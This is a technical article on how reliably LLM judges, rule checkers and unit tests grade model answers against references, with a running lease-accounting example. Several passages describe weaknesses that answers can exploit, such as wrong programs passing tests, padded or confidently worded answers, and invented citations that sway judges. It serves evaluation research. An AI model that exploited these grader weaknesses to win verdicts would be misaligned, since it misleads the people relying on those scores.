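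For Abigail's lease, a subtly wrong reference might charge twelve months of expense to 2023 instead of nine, giving $10,500. A judge using this reference would reject the correct $7,875. It would still reject $3,000, but it would accept $10,500 from any model that also failed to account for the lease's April start, so training against the reference would reward that mistake.

The small difference between the first two rows suggests a cheaper way to get references. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a team can have a model write the answers and people check them. But the experiment covered only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and GPT-4o got about a third of the finance questions wrong. An expert would still have to notice those errors and write the correct answers.

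### When the judge ignores the reference

The judges did not always follow the wrong references. Sometimes they marked an answer as matching the reference when it did not, and in a few cases a judge identified the mistake in the reference and graded the answer correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test of whether judges follow wrong references, with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions.

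They replaced the original reference for each question with a false one, then wrote one sentence-length answer to match the original and another to match the false one, which gave four pairings of reference and answer. For example, the question might be which organ pumps blood around the body, and the false reference might be "kidney".

| Reference | Answer being judged | Verdict that follows the reference |
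|---|---|---|
| Heart (original) | Heart | Correct |
| Heart (original) | Kidney | Incorrect |
| Kidney (swapped) | Kidney | Correct |
| Kidney (swapped) | Heart | Incorrect |

A judge's accuracy with the original reference is its average over the first two pairings, and its accuracy with the swapped reference is its average over the last two. "Correct" here means only that the answer agrees with the reference. With the swapped reference, a judge that always relied on its own knowledge would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%.

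Lee and colleagues made two main kinds of swap. A random swap used the answer to another question in the same dataset, matched by type, so a person replaced a person. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The next table gives results for SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: swapped reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: swapped reference |
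|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

With random swaps, GPT-4o scored about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. That fits a more detailed breakdown by Lee and colleagues, in which accuracy fell most on the third pairing, where the answer matched the false reference. Llama 3.3 70B scored well below 50%, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference. Even if it rejected every answer in the third pairing, it must have accepted more than a quarter of those in the fourth.

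Lee and colleagues argue that greater capability does not solve the problem. This holds for model size, since Qwen 2.5 72B lost more accuracy under random swaps than the 32B version. But their table contradicts the broader claim. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points where GPT-4o lost 48.7, and it never lost more than 2.8 across all four datasets and both kinds of swap. Turning on reasoning cut Qwen-3-30B's loss from 49.3 points to 13.8.

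The Qwen comparison is the better evidence that reasoning helps, since GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. But prompting a judge to reason first may not improve it. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points under random swaps, though it shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 under plausible swaps. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the random-swap loss to 34.1 points, still far too large. A team using an older judge would do better to replace it than to keep rewriting the prompt.

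### Trusting the reference too much or too little

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges followed false references, while Lee and colleagues found that judges ignored them. The most likely reason is that the judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment were more confident in their own answers. Nearly every model can correctly state that the heart pumps blood, but a judge with low confidence about how to account for a lease has little basis for rejecting a worked solution that ends in $10,500.

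Several of Lee and colleagues' other results support this. The judge's accuracy barely changed when they chose a swapped reference that matched what it already believed. Judges followed references less when the fact never changes, and more when it changes quickly. Random swaps, which often produced absurd answers, reduced accuracy more than plausible ones did. But the two experiments also differed in the form of the reference. Krumdick and colleagues supplied full worked answers, and a chain of reasoning may be more persuasive than a bare name. Nobody has yet varied the judge's confidence and the form of the reference separately.

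Mistakes in references for obscure questions are therefore the most dangerous, because the judge is unlikely to catch them. On familiar questions, a judge may override a bad reference, but it may also override a good one that reflects a recent change. Lee and colleagues count any departure from the reference as an error, but every swapped reference was false by design, so some of those departures would be useful to someone who wants true verdicts. GPT-5's high score means that it follows the reference even when the reference is false, so a team that uses such a judge has even more reason to make sure its references are right.

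### Checking a reference

The safest check begins with someone solving the question without seeing the reference, because a reviewer who reads a plausible answer first may follow its reasoning, including any mistake. For Abigail's lease, a second accountant would get only the question. Strong models can also attempt the question several times. Zhai and colleagues did this, and their reviewers compared up to eight attempts per model with the reference.

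If there are too many questions for people to solve again, they should start with those on which strong models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the reference. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because models can make the same mistake as the reference or remember it from training. Only the random sample can be used to estimate the error rate among these remaining questions. If 5 of 100 sampled references are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. Even a 5% error rate matters when models do well, because a perfect model would score only about 95%.

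The next step is to compare the answers. Suppose the second accountant divides the cost of the lease by days instead of months. The lease lasts 731 days, of which 275 fall in 2023, so the expense comes to about $7,900 rather than $7,875. Neither accountant has made an arithmetic mistake. Their answers differ because the question does not specify how to divide the cost.

A third expert should settle such disputes by examining the reasons for each answer, since a majority of reviewers may have made the same assumption. OpenAI had its reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro reach their own judgment before they saw the automated analysis, then sent disagreements for further review. In the lease case, the expert could add "count whole months" to the question or accept both figures. Changing the question is simpler if no one has answered it yet, because otherwise the team would have to collect new answers,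 as Epoch AI did when it corrected a faulty problem and ran its leading models on it again. If the experts cannot agree, the team should remove the question from automatic judging, or at least mark it as uncertain and note the expertise needed to settle it.

The reference also needs a date. Abigail's accounts depend on the version of IFRS 16 that applied to the year ending 31 December 2023, and a change to the standard could make the same answer wrong for a later year. Recording the date and the source of the rule lets the team find the affected references when the rule changes. It also gives the judge a reason to accept an answer that contradicts what it learned in training, though Lee and colleagues did not test whether a date would help.

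Finally, whoever approves the reference should write down which other answers count as right. For the lease, they should decide whether $7,900 is acceptable, whether it is still acceptable if someone reached it by counting months and rounding, and whether a response that gives the expense but omits the $4,875 accrual answers the question. An expert who has just solved the problem can make these decisions in a minute or two, but a program or model given only "7,875" has no reliable way to make them.

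## Comparing an answer with the reference

Few right answers match the reference character for character. If the reference is 7,875, a model may write "$7,875.00" or give the figure mid-sentence, and the judge has to accept either as a match. For short answers, the judge is usually a rule checker or a model verifier. For code, it is usually a suite of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while unit tests and model verifiers more often err by accepting wrong ones.

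### How a rule checker works

A rule checker extracts the final answer from the output, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used checker for mathematics, works this way. The conversion is needed because a correct answer can be written differently from the reference. For example, if a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads and the reference is 0.5, the answers 1/2 and 50% are also correct.

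Math-Verify extracts each answer by searching the output for patterns, starting with the most specific answer formats. It then converts the answer to an expression in SymPy, an algebra library. This step, called normalization, removes units and stray formatting, turns 50% into 0.5 and keeps 1/2 as a fraction. Finally, Math-Verify compares the expression with the reference. If the two are not identical, it checks whether their values agree within a set tolerance, or whether their difference is zero. By these rules, all three answers should pass.

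Other checkers treat the same answers differently. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a simplified version of the evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models, deletes the percent sign, so 50% becomes 50. To keep that answer from failing, it accepts any answer equal to the reference, 100 times the reference or a hundredth of it. So 50% passes, but so does 0.5%, which becomes 0.5. If the reference is Abigail's expense of $7,875, an answer of $787,500 also passes.

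Extraction can also go wrong before any comparison. ModelScope's code looks for an answer in a box, where models usually put a final answer in mathematics, and then for a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the output. If a model correctly writes that Abigail's expense is $7,875 and then adds that her accrual is $4,875, the code takes 4,875 and rejects the answer. It would accept the wrong answer "the expense is $3,000, not $7,875". It extracts the reference in the same way, so it would read a reference stored as a bare 1/2 as 2. A checker in the machine-learning library PyTorch instead looks for the model's answer between two tags. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

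These checkers compare the output r with the reference g and ignore the question q, so they can't detect that 0.5 is the wrong form when the question asks for a fraction. Math-Verify has a special rule for one such case. If the reference is an inequality, such as 1 < x < 2, it accepts the interval (1, 2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. Without this rule, a model asked to solve an inequality could be marked correct for repeating it.

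### How often rule checkers reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule checkers on outputs from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions came from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset that also covers subjects such as finance. GPT-4o supplied the gold labels, which agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93).

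They reported precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Recall is therefore one minus the false negative rate.

| Rule checker | Precision, mathematics | Average recall, mathematics | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
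| Math-Verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

Verl's checker mostly compares strings, which probably explains its low recall. But the other checkers also rejected right answers, such as 45° when the reference was π/4. Recall was lower for outputs from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only those models solve the harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to compare.

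High precision does not guarantee a low false positive rate, because precision also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. More reassuringly, a study that Gupta and Joshi cite measured the errors directly and found that a rule checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, though it rejected 10.4% of right ones.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested which forms cause the rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. A checker that tidies up strings and compares them accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. One that tries strings, then numbers, then algebra accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% when it read LaTeX, the standard typesetting code for mathematics, and 53.8% when it read only plain expressions. Each configuration was scored only on the kinds of rewrite it is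 supposed to handle, so the four percentages come from slightly different sets.

Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures on LaTeX. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The string checker had more trouble with changes between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and rejected 25.4% of them. Only one of three configurations accepted answers with a percent sign, although Xin had just 20 such cases.

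These percentages are not error rates on real outputs, because models produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others. The 53.8% is also a poor guide to Math-Verify in normal use, since Hugging Face recommends reading both LaTeX and plain expressions in a model's output. But the choice of checker can change published results. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the company re-scored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because the old mathematics checker was faulty.

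Xin also found a false positive that a test on ordinary outputs could easily miss. The checker that tries several methods allowed answers to differ from the reference by 0.01%. When an answer was off by one, the checker rejected it every time the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged from 10,000 upwards. It would reject 7,876 instead of 7,875 for Abigail's expense, but if her company leased ten times as many telephones, it would accept 78,751 instead of 78,750. A team can find errors like this by testing the checker on answers that are only slightly wrong.

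### Unit tests accept wrong programs

Unit tests check what a program does, so they can accept correct programs that are written very differently. But they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Suppose a program calculates the first year's expense for a lease, and every test uses a lease that starts on 1 January. A program that always charges twelve months will pass, even though it would overstate the expense for a lease that starts later in the year.

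*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that, in a random sample of 300 programming problems, an average of 8.27% of the wrong programs for a problem passed all its original tests. After the researchers added generated tests, the average fell to 2.11%, and the number of problems where more than 5% of wrong programs passed fell from 81 to 27.

Adding tests cannot increase the false positive rate, because a program still has to pass all the old ones. But it can increase the false negative rate if a new test is too slow or checks for something the problem did not require. So the researchers ran the new tests on programs already judged correct. If one new test rejects many of these programs, the test is probably faulty. If several different tests reject the same group of programs, the programs are more likely to share a real bug.

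Published error rates for unit tests are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 1.85%, meaning that 4 of the 216 programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution were wrong. The 8.27% is instead the share of wrong programs that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the model-written programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those disputed programs were wrong.

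Deliberately searching for wrong fixes that pass the tests exposes more gaps in the tests than checking ordinary outputs does. In another study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, repeated attempts produced such a fix for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Unit tests can also reject correct fixes, as OpenAI found in its audits.

### A model verifier on the lease question

A model verifier can use the question to interpret an answer. One of the prompts that Huang and colleagues used gives the verifier the question, the reference and the model's answer. The verifier must compare the two answers without solving the problem itself, explain the comparison and finish with 1 if they are equivalent or 0 if not. For the lease question, the inputs and the correct verdict might be as follows.

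| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What should Abigail's accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 show for the telephone lease? |
| Reference | An expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is accrued |
| Answer | Nine months at $875 a month; she has paid $3,000 and still owes the rest |
| Correct verdict | 1 |

A rule checker would reject this answer because neither 7,875 nor 4,875 appears in it. The verifier has to multiply 9 by 875 to get the first figure, then subtract 3,000 to get the second. It should return 0 for an answer of $3,000. If the answer is just "$7,875", the verdict depends on whether the accrual is required, so the prompt should specify whether it is.

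This flexibility brings more false positives. In the MATH-500 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while the rule checker accepted none. The model verifier still rejected 16.2% of right answers.

Huang and colleagues' results show how much a verifier's error rate depends on the answers it is tested on. On all the mathematics outputs, Qwen 2.5 7B had a precision of at least 0.98 and a recall between 0.88 and 0.95. On the outputs that the rule checker Math-Verify had not accepted, its precision averaged 0.84 and its recall 0.51. A smaller model trained for verification did better on these outputs, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. A verifier can therefore look reliable when most comparisons are easy and still do badly on answers that a rule checker can't match. Some model verifiers also accept answers with no content, even when they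 are given the reference.

### Lists, formulas and equivalent wording

VerifyBench has equal numbers of each type of answer, so it shows which types are hard to judge. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from about 1.45 million outputs. They had five models judge whether each output was correct and picked out those on which the models split three to two. People then labelled a selection of these, leaving 1,000 outputs, of which 291 were right and 709 wrong.

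| Set and judge | Numbers | Formulas and other expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench: Math-Verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| VerifyBench: GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| VerifyBench: gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| VerifyBench: CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
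| Hard: Math-Verify | 84.5% | 83.0% | 68.4% | 78.3% | 76.0% |
| Hard: GPT-4o | 71.4% | 65.9% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| Hard: gpt-oss-120b | 84.1% | 80.7% | 92.6% | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| Hard: CompassVerifier-32B | 80.6% | 83.0% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 87.9% |

gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained for verification, tie for the best average on the hard set at 87.9%. The paper's text gives 72.4%, which contradicts its table.

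On the hard set, a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o's 72.6%. Math-Verify's 76.0% partly reflects its tendency to reject answers, since it scored only 67.0% on VerifyBench, where half the outputs are right. The five models used to select the hard cases are at a disadvantage. On each case, at least two of them were wrong, so their average accuracy on those verdicts could be no higher than 60%.

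Answers with several values were a common source of error. GPT-4o scored 87.1% on these, against 94.8% for numerical answers overall. The verifier must use the question to determine whether order matters. If an equation has the solutions 2 and 5, it should accept them in either order, but if the answer is the point (2, 5), it should reject (5, 2). Yan and colleagues found that models often rejected a list just because its order differed from the reference.

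The verifier has to do some algebra to compare formulas. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference was the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the output was n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The two are equal but look so different that a verifier may reject the output without simplifying it. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on equations and 90.2% on expressions in general.

An answer can have the same meaning as the reference but different wording. "An accrual of $4,875" and "a liability of $4,875 for rent not yet paid" mean the same thing here, but recognizing that takes some knowledge of accounting. GPT-4o scored 85.3% when it had to compare meanings and 93.3% when the answer was a specific word or phrase.

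### Cues that come with a reference

When a judge compares an answer with a reference, the result can depend on things that have little to do with whether the answer is right, most obviously its format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each output with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. On open-ended mathematics, Llama 3 70B failed to follow this format more than 60% of the time. A rule-based checker underestimated its accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the checker failed to extract the answer.

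Shared wording is another cue. For questions about a passage, the rule checker used by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The score is twice the length of that sequence, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose the reference for the start of Abigail's lease is "1 April 2023" and the pass mark is 0.5.

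| Answer | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2023 | 6/6 = 1.00 | Accept |
| The lease of the sales team telephones began on 1 April 2023 | 6/15 = 0.40 | Reject |
| 1 April 2024 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Accept |

The checker rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence but accepts the wrong year. In the experiment, Gemma 3 4B almost always followed the required format on these questions, but failed matches, often on wordy answers, made its measured accuracy 30.8 points too low.

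As a remedy, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small, 210-million-parameter classifier that takes the question, the reference and the output as input. Its labels matched the gold labels on 93.7% of outputs for MATH, compared with 73.3% for the rule checker. The same language model produced the classifier's training labels and the gold labels, which probably raised the classifier's score somewhat. However, people agreed with a sample of that model's labels 97.5% of the time.

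A correct final answer can also come from wrong reasoning. A model might work out Abigail's annual cost as $10,500 and then take three quarters of it because she makes three payments. The result, $7,875, is correct, but the reason to take three quarters is that nine months of the lease fall in 2023. A checker that sees only the final figure will accept the answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting it is a false positive only if the judge is meant to assess the reasoning. In that case, the judge needs to see the model's steps and a reference that includes the correct steps.

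Finally, a reference can lead the judge to penalize correct content that the reference lacks, as happened with the news summaries in FRANK. The wording of the prompt may contribute. Huang and colleagues ask the judge whether the two answers express the same information, and strictly, they don't if one adds a correct note about how to disclose the lease. It may be better to have the judge check that the answer includes everything the question requires and contradicts nothing in the reference. The verifier can then assess any additional claims separately or leave them out of the verdict.

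### Usual errors and remedies

| Checker | Usual error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker for mathematics or short answers | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Fix the handling of spaces, punctuation and units; specify the answer format; test it on rewritten references and near misses; have a model review rejections |
| Word-overlap score, such as ROUGE-L | Rejects long right answers and accepts wrong ones with similar wording | Use a trained classifier or a model verifier |
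| Unit tests | Accept wrong programs that fail only on untested inputs | Add varied tests, then run them on programs known to be correct |
| General language model as verifier | Accepts wrong answers | Use a stronger or specially trained verifier, and check a sample of accepted answers by hand |
| Model trained for verification | Makes fewer errors, but misses some valid variants | List the acceptable variants with the reference |

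## Judging without a reference

A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that it could not determine the cost from the three passages it had retrieved. Kumar and colleagues found this answer in RAGTruth, a collection of assistants' answers in which people have marked the errors. They showed the answer alone to a judge three times, and it found no errors each time. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

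The judge saw only the answer, so it could only compare the text with its own knowledge, check it for contradictions and consider how it was written. An answer that politely declines to guess passes all three checks.

### What the judge falls back on

A judge that sees a question often works out its own answer and uses that as the reference. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, noticed this in the written reasoning of judges checking solutions to problems. This works well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in that experiment rejected 0.6% of right answers in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution.

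Kumar and colleagues suspect that the same habit explains their HaluEval result. The judge rejected 54% of correct answers when the prompt included the question and 20% when it did not, although the prompts also differed in wording. When given a passage containing the facts, the judge rejected 15%.

Checking a text for internal contradictions requires no outside knowledge, but most false statements don't contradict the text around them. When Kumar and colleagues added a detector for internal contradictions to a judge that could not see the retrieved passages, the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, and its false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. The marked errors contradicted the passages but not the rest of the answer. Similarly, an answer that records $3,000 as Abigail's expense and concludes that she owes nothing more for 2023 is consistent, but both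 statements are wrong.

### Why stronger models are harder to judge

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for a judge to spot without a reference. Zhou and colleagues measured this with 15 language models, each of which both wrote and judged answers, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions about college-level knowledge and 901 reasoning questions. Each model answered every question 64 times. The judges read eight of those answers, half of them wrong where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting each one. The researchers labelled the answers right or wrong using reference answers that the judges did not see.

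In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from the same set of problems, which every model had answered wrongly at least once, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model is more likely to overlook something early and then reason correctly from there. On the lease question, a weak model might write that nine months at $875 comes to $7,200. A stronger one might miss the April start date and charge twelve months, which gives an expense of $10,500 and an accrual of $7,500. Every later step follows from that mistake, so only someone who rereads the question will see it.

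The fall from 68% to 17% may also be partly because the judge and the stronger author are both Qwen models, and judges sometimes favour related models. Faulty answer keys may have contributed too, since a larger share of a strong model's "wrong" answers may be right. But the same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every judge.

In practice, a judge improves a weak model's results much more than a strong one's. Suppose a weak model answers 50 of 100 problems correctly, a strong one answers 90 correctly, and the judge accepts every right answer. If the judge catches 68% of the weak model's mistakes, it lets through 16, and the share of wrong answers falls from 50% before judging to 24% among accepted answers. If it catches 17% of the strong model's mistakes, the share falls only from 10% to about 8%.

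A better judge does not necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues found that when strong models wrote the outputs, using GPT-4o as the judge improved the results little more than using Qwen 2.5 7B. On the hardest mathematics problems they analysed, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 as judges became more capable. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges will do better on the same problems, but they also have to judge outputs from newer models.

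### Cues that sway the verdict

If neither knowledge nor consistency decides the verdict, the judge can rely only on how the answer looks and sounds. Researchers measure the effect of such cues in two main ways. The first, used in *Judging the Judges* (2026), shows the judge pairs of answers that deserve a tie. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in 25%, its length bias is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The second adds the cue to the wrong answer and counts how often the judge still chooses the right one.

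In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the second approach to test three recent judges on about 500 pairs for each cue. For position, they instead counted how often the judge gave the same verdict after they swapped the two answers.

| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer is longer | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Wrong answer sounds more confident | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
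| Wrong answer has more formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answer has invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 87.4% | 80.0% | 83.7% |

The judges might have chosen some wrong answers without the cues, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of each cue. Still, confident wording and neat formatting rarely fooled these judges. For the confidence test, the researchers rewrote wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and made the right answers hesitant, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose correctly 99% of the time. This test and the citation test both used questions from TruthfulQA, so the much lower scores on the citation test probably reflect the citations themselves.

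Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated the effects of cues from chance more carefully. They sent each prompt twice to see how often a judge's verdict changed without a cue, then counted the additional changes when they introduced one. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 extra verdicts in 100 for five judges released in 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

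However, Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, and all eight showed position bias, with up to 24 extra changes in 100. These models return a probability for each option without writing any text, and they cost far less to run. A team can remove the bias by asking the model in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which doubles the cost.

Some judges now penalise length instead of rewarding it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant sentences, all five of the 2026 judges turned against it too often, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The change may be partly good judgement, since padding arguably makes an answer worse. Other judges still prefer long answers. Gemma 4 26B chose the longer, wrong answer in almost a quarter of the pairs in the table, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports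 that some judges of combined images and text strongly favour length.

Citations can also help or hurt an answer. The judges tested by Yin and colleagues were often misled by invented citations, while those tested by Lukassen and colleagues tended to reject a better answer because it had a citation. The difference is probably due to how plausible the citations were. Yin and colleagues worked them into the prose, along with institutions and scholarly jargon, whereas Lukassen and colleagues attached a generated book title, web address or quotation, and they admit that some were implausible. Emotional wording also remains a problem. The 2026 judges reacted to a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone at least as strongly as the older judges did, although rewriting the answers to add the tone may have made them less clear.

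A warning in the prompt can help. When Yin and colleagues told the judge to watch for unearned authority, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the citation pairs rose from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma 4 26B's rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. The same kind of warning did not help with formatting, where all three judges scored slightly lower with it.

The researchers also tried having the judge review its first verdict for bias and then decide again, which improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue. Gemma's score on the length pairs rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. But on the citation pairs, the review corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the warning corrected 62. In its review, Claude typically recognized that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

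### Preference for its own writing

Neither of those experiments compared judging with and without a reference, so they don't show whether a reference would weaken the effect of length, tone, formatting or position. The evidence is better on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs.

On average, the judges tested by Krumdick and colleagues accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, with every kind of reference in the experiment. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or one they had written themselves. A human-written reference narrowed the gap but did not close it. Krumdick and colleagues warn that giving a judge its own answer as the reference can lead to more self-preference than giving it no reference, even if people have checked that answer.

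For judges of images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference both with and without references.

The size of the bias varies widely between judges. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings that models gave their own answers with the ratings from other judges on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges generally gave higher scores to text from their own model family even under a neutral label, so they were not reacting to the model's name. Claude Sonnet was the exception and gave its own family lower scores.

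Some apparent self-preference comes from shared mistakes. A judge that would itself book $3,000 as Abigail's expense will accept that figure from any model, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

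This distinction may explain why a reference reduces the gap without removing it. A reference corrects the mistaken belief about the lease but has no obvious effect on a preference for familiar phrasing. Self-preference also seems to matter less when requirements are easy to check. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist correct fixes to their own drafts more than to other drafts, and found little or no sign that they do.

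### Supplying the source

Without a reference, the most useful thing to give the judge is the material that the output must be consistent with. Kumar and colleagues tested this with LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They gave 100 claims from each collection to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Including the document raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795.

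The cheapest of these judges did far better with the document than any of them did without it, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much. This makes sense because many of the claims depend on what a particular document says, which general knowledge can't supply. Providing the document helped much less on some other tasks. For summaries of long documents in HaluEval, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not make good use of so much text.

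The judge may need only a small part of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. For the lease, the equivalent extract would be the payment dates and the paragraphs of IFRS 16 on low-value assets.

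Supplying the wrong extract does more harm than supplying too much text. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when it had a source from a different question, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source lowered recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The FRANK experiment showed that a reference summary can cause similar trouble.

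The judge's instructions also affect its accuracy. In a follow-up analysis of the same 166 answers, providing the source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, while defining what counts as an error, much as a rubric does, reduced false alarms the most. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms further, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss of recall. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging made it less accurate.

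Incomplete evidence can be worse than no evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to catch answers that cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges could read the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some conditions, they also saw an entry from a record of replacements. For 24 of the 48 replacements, the researchers deleted the link from the record, so it listed the old standard as still in force.

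| Judge | Faults caught from the texts alone | Faults caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

When the judges had only the texts, they mostly worked out the replacement from them. When they also had the record, they tended to rely on it instead. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. A list of amendments to IFRS 16 that leaves out the latest one could mislead a judge of Abigail's accounts in the same way.

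### Judges that search for evidence

When the team has no source, the judge can look for one. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that checks answers to factual questions by searching the web. The judge writes a query, summarizes what it finds and considers whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the judge refines the next query. It then gives a verdict based on what it has collected.

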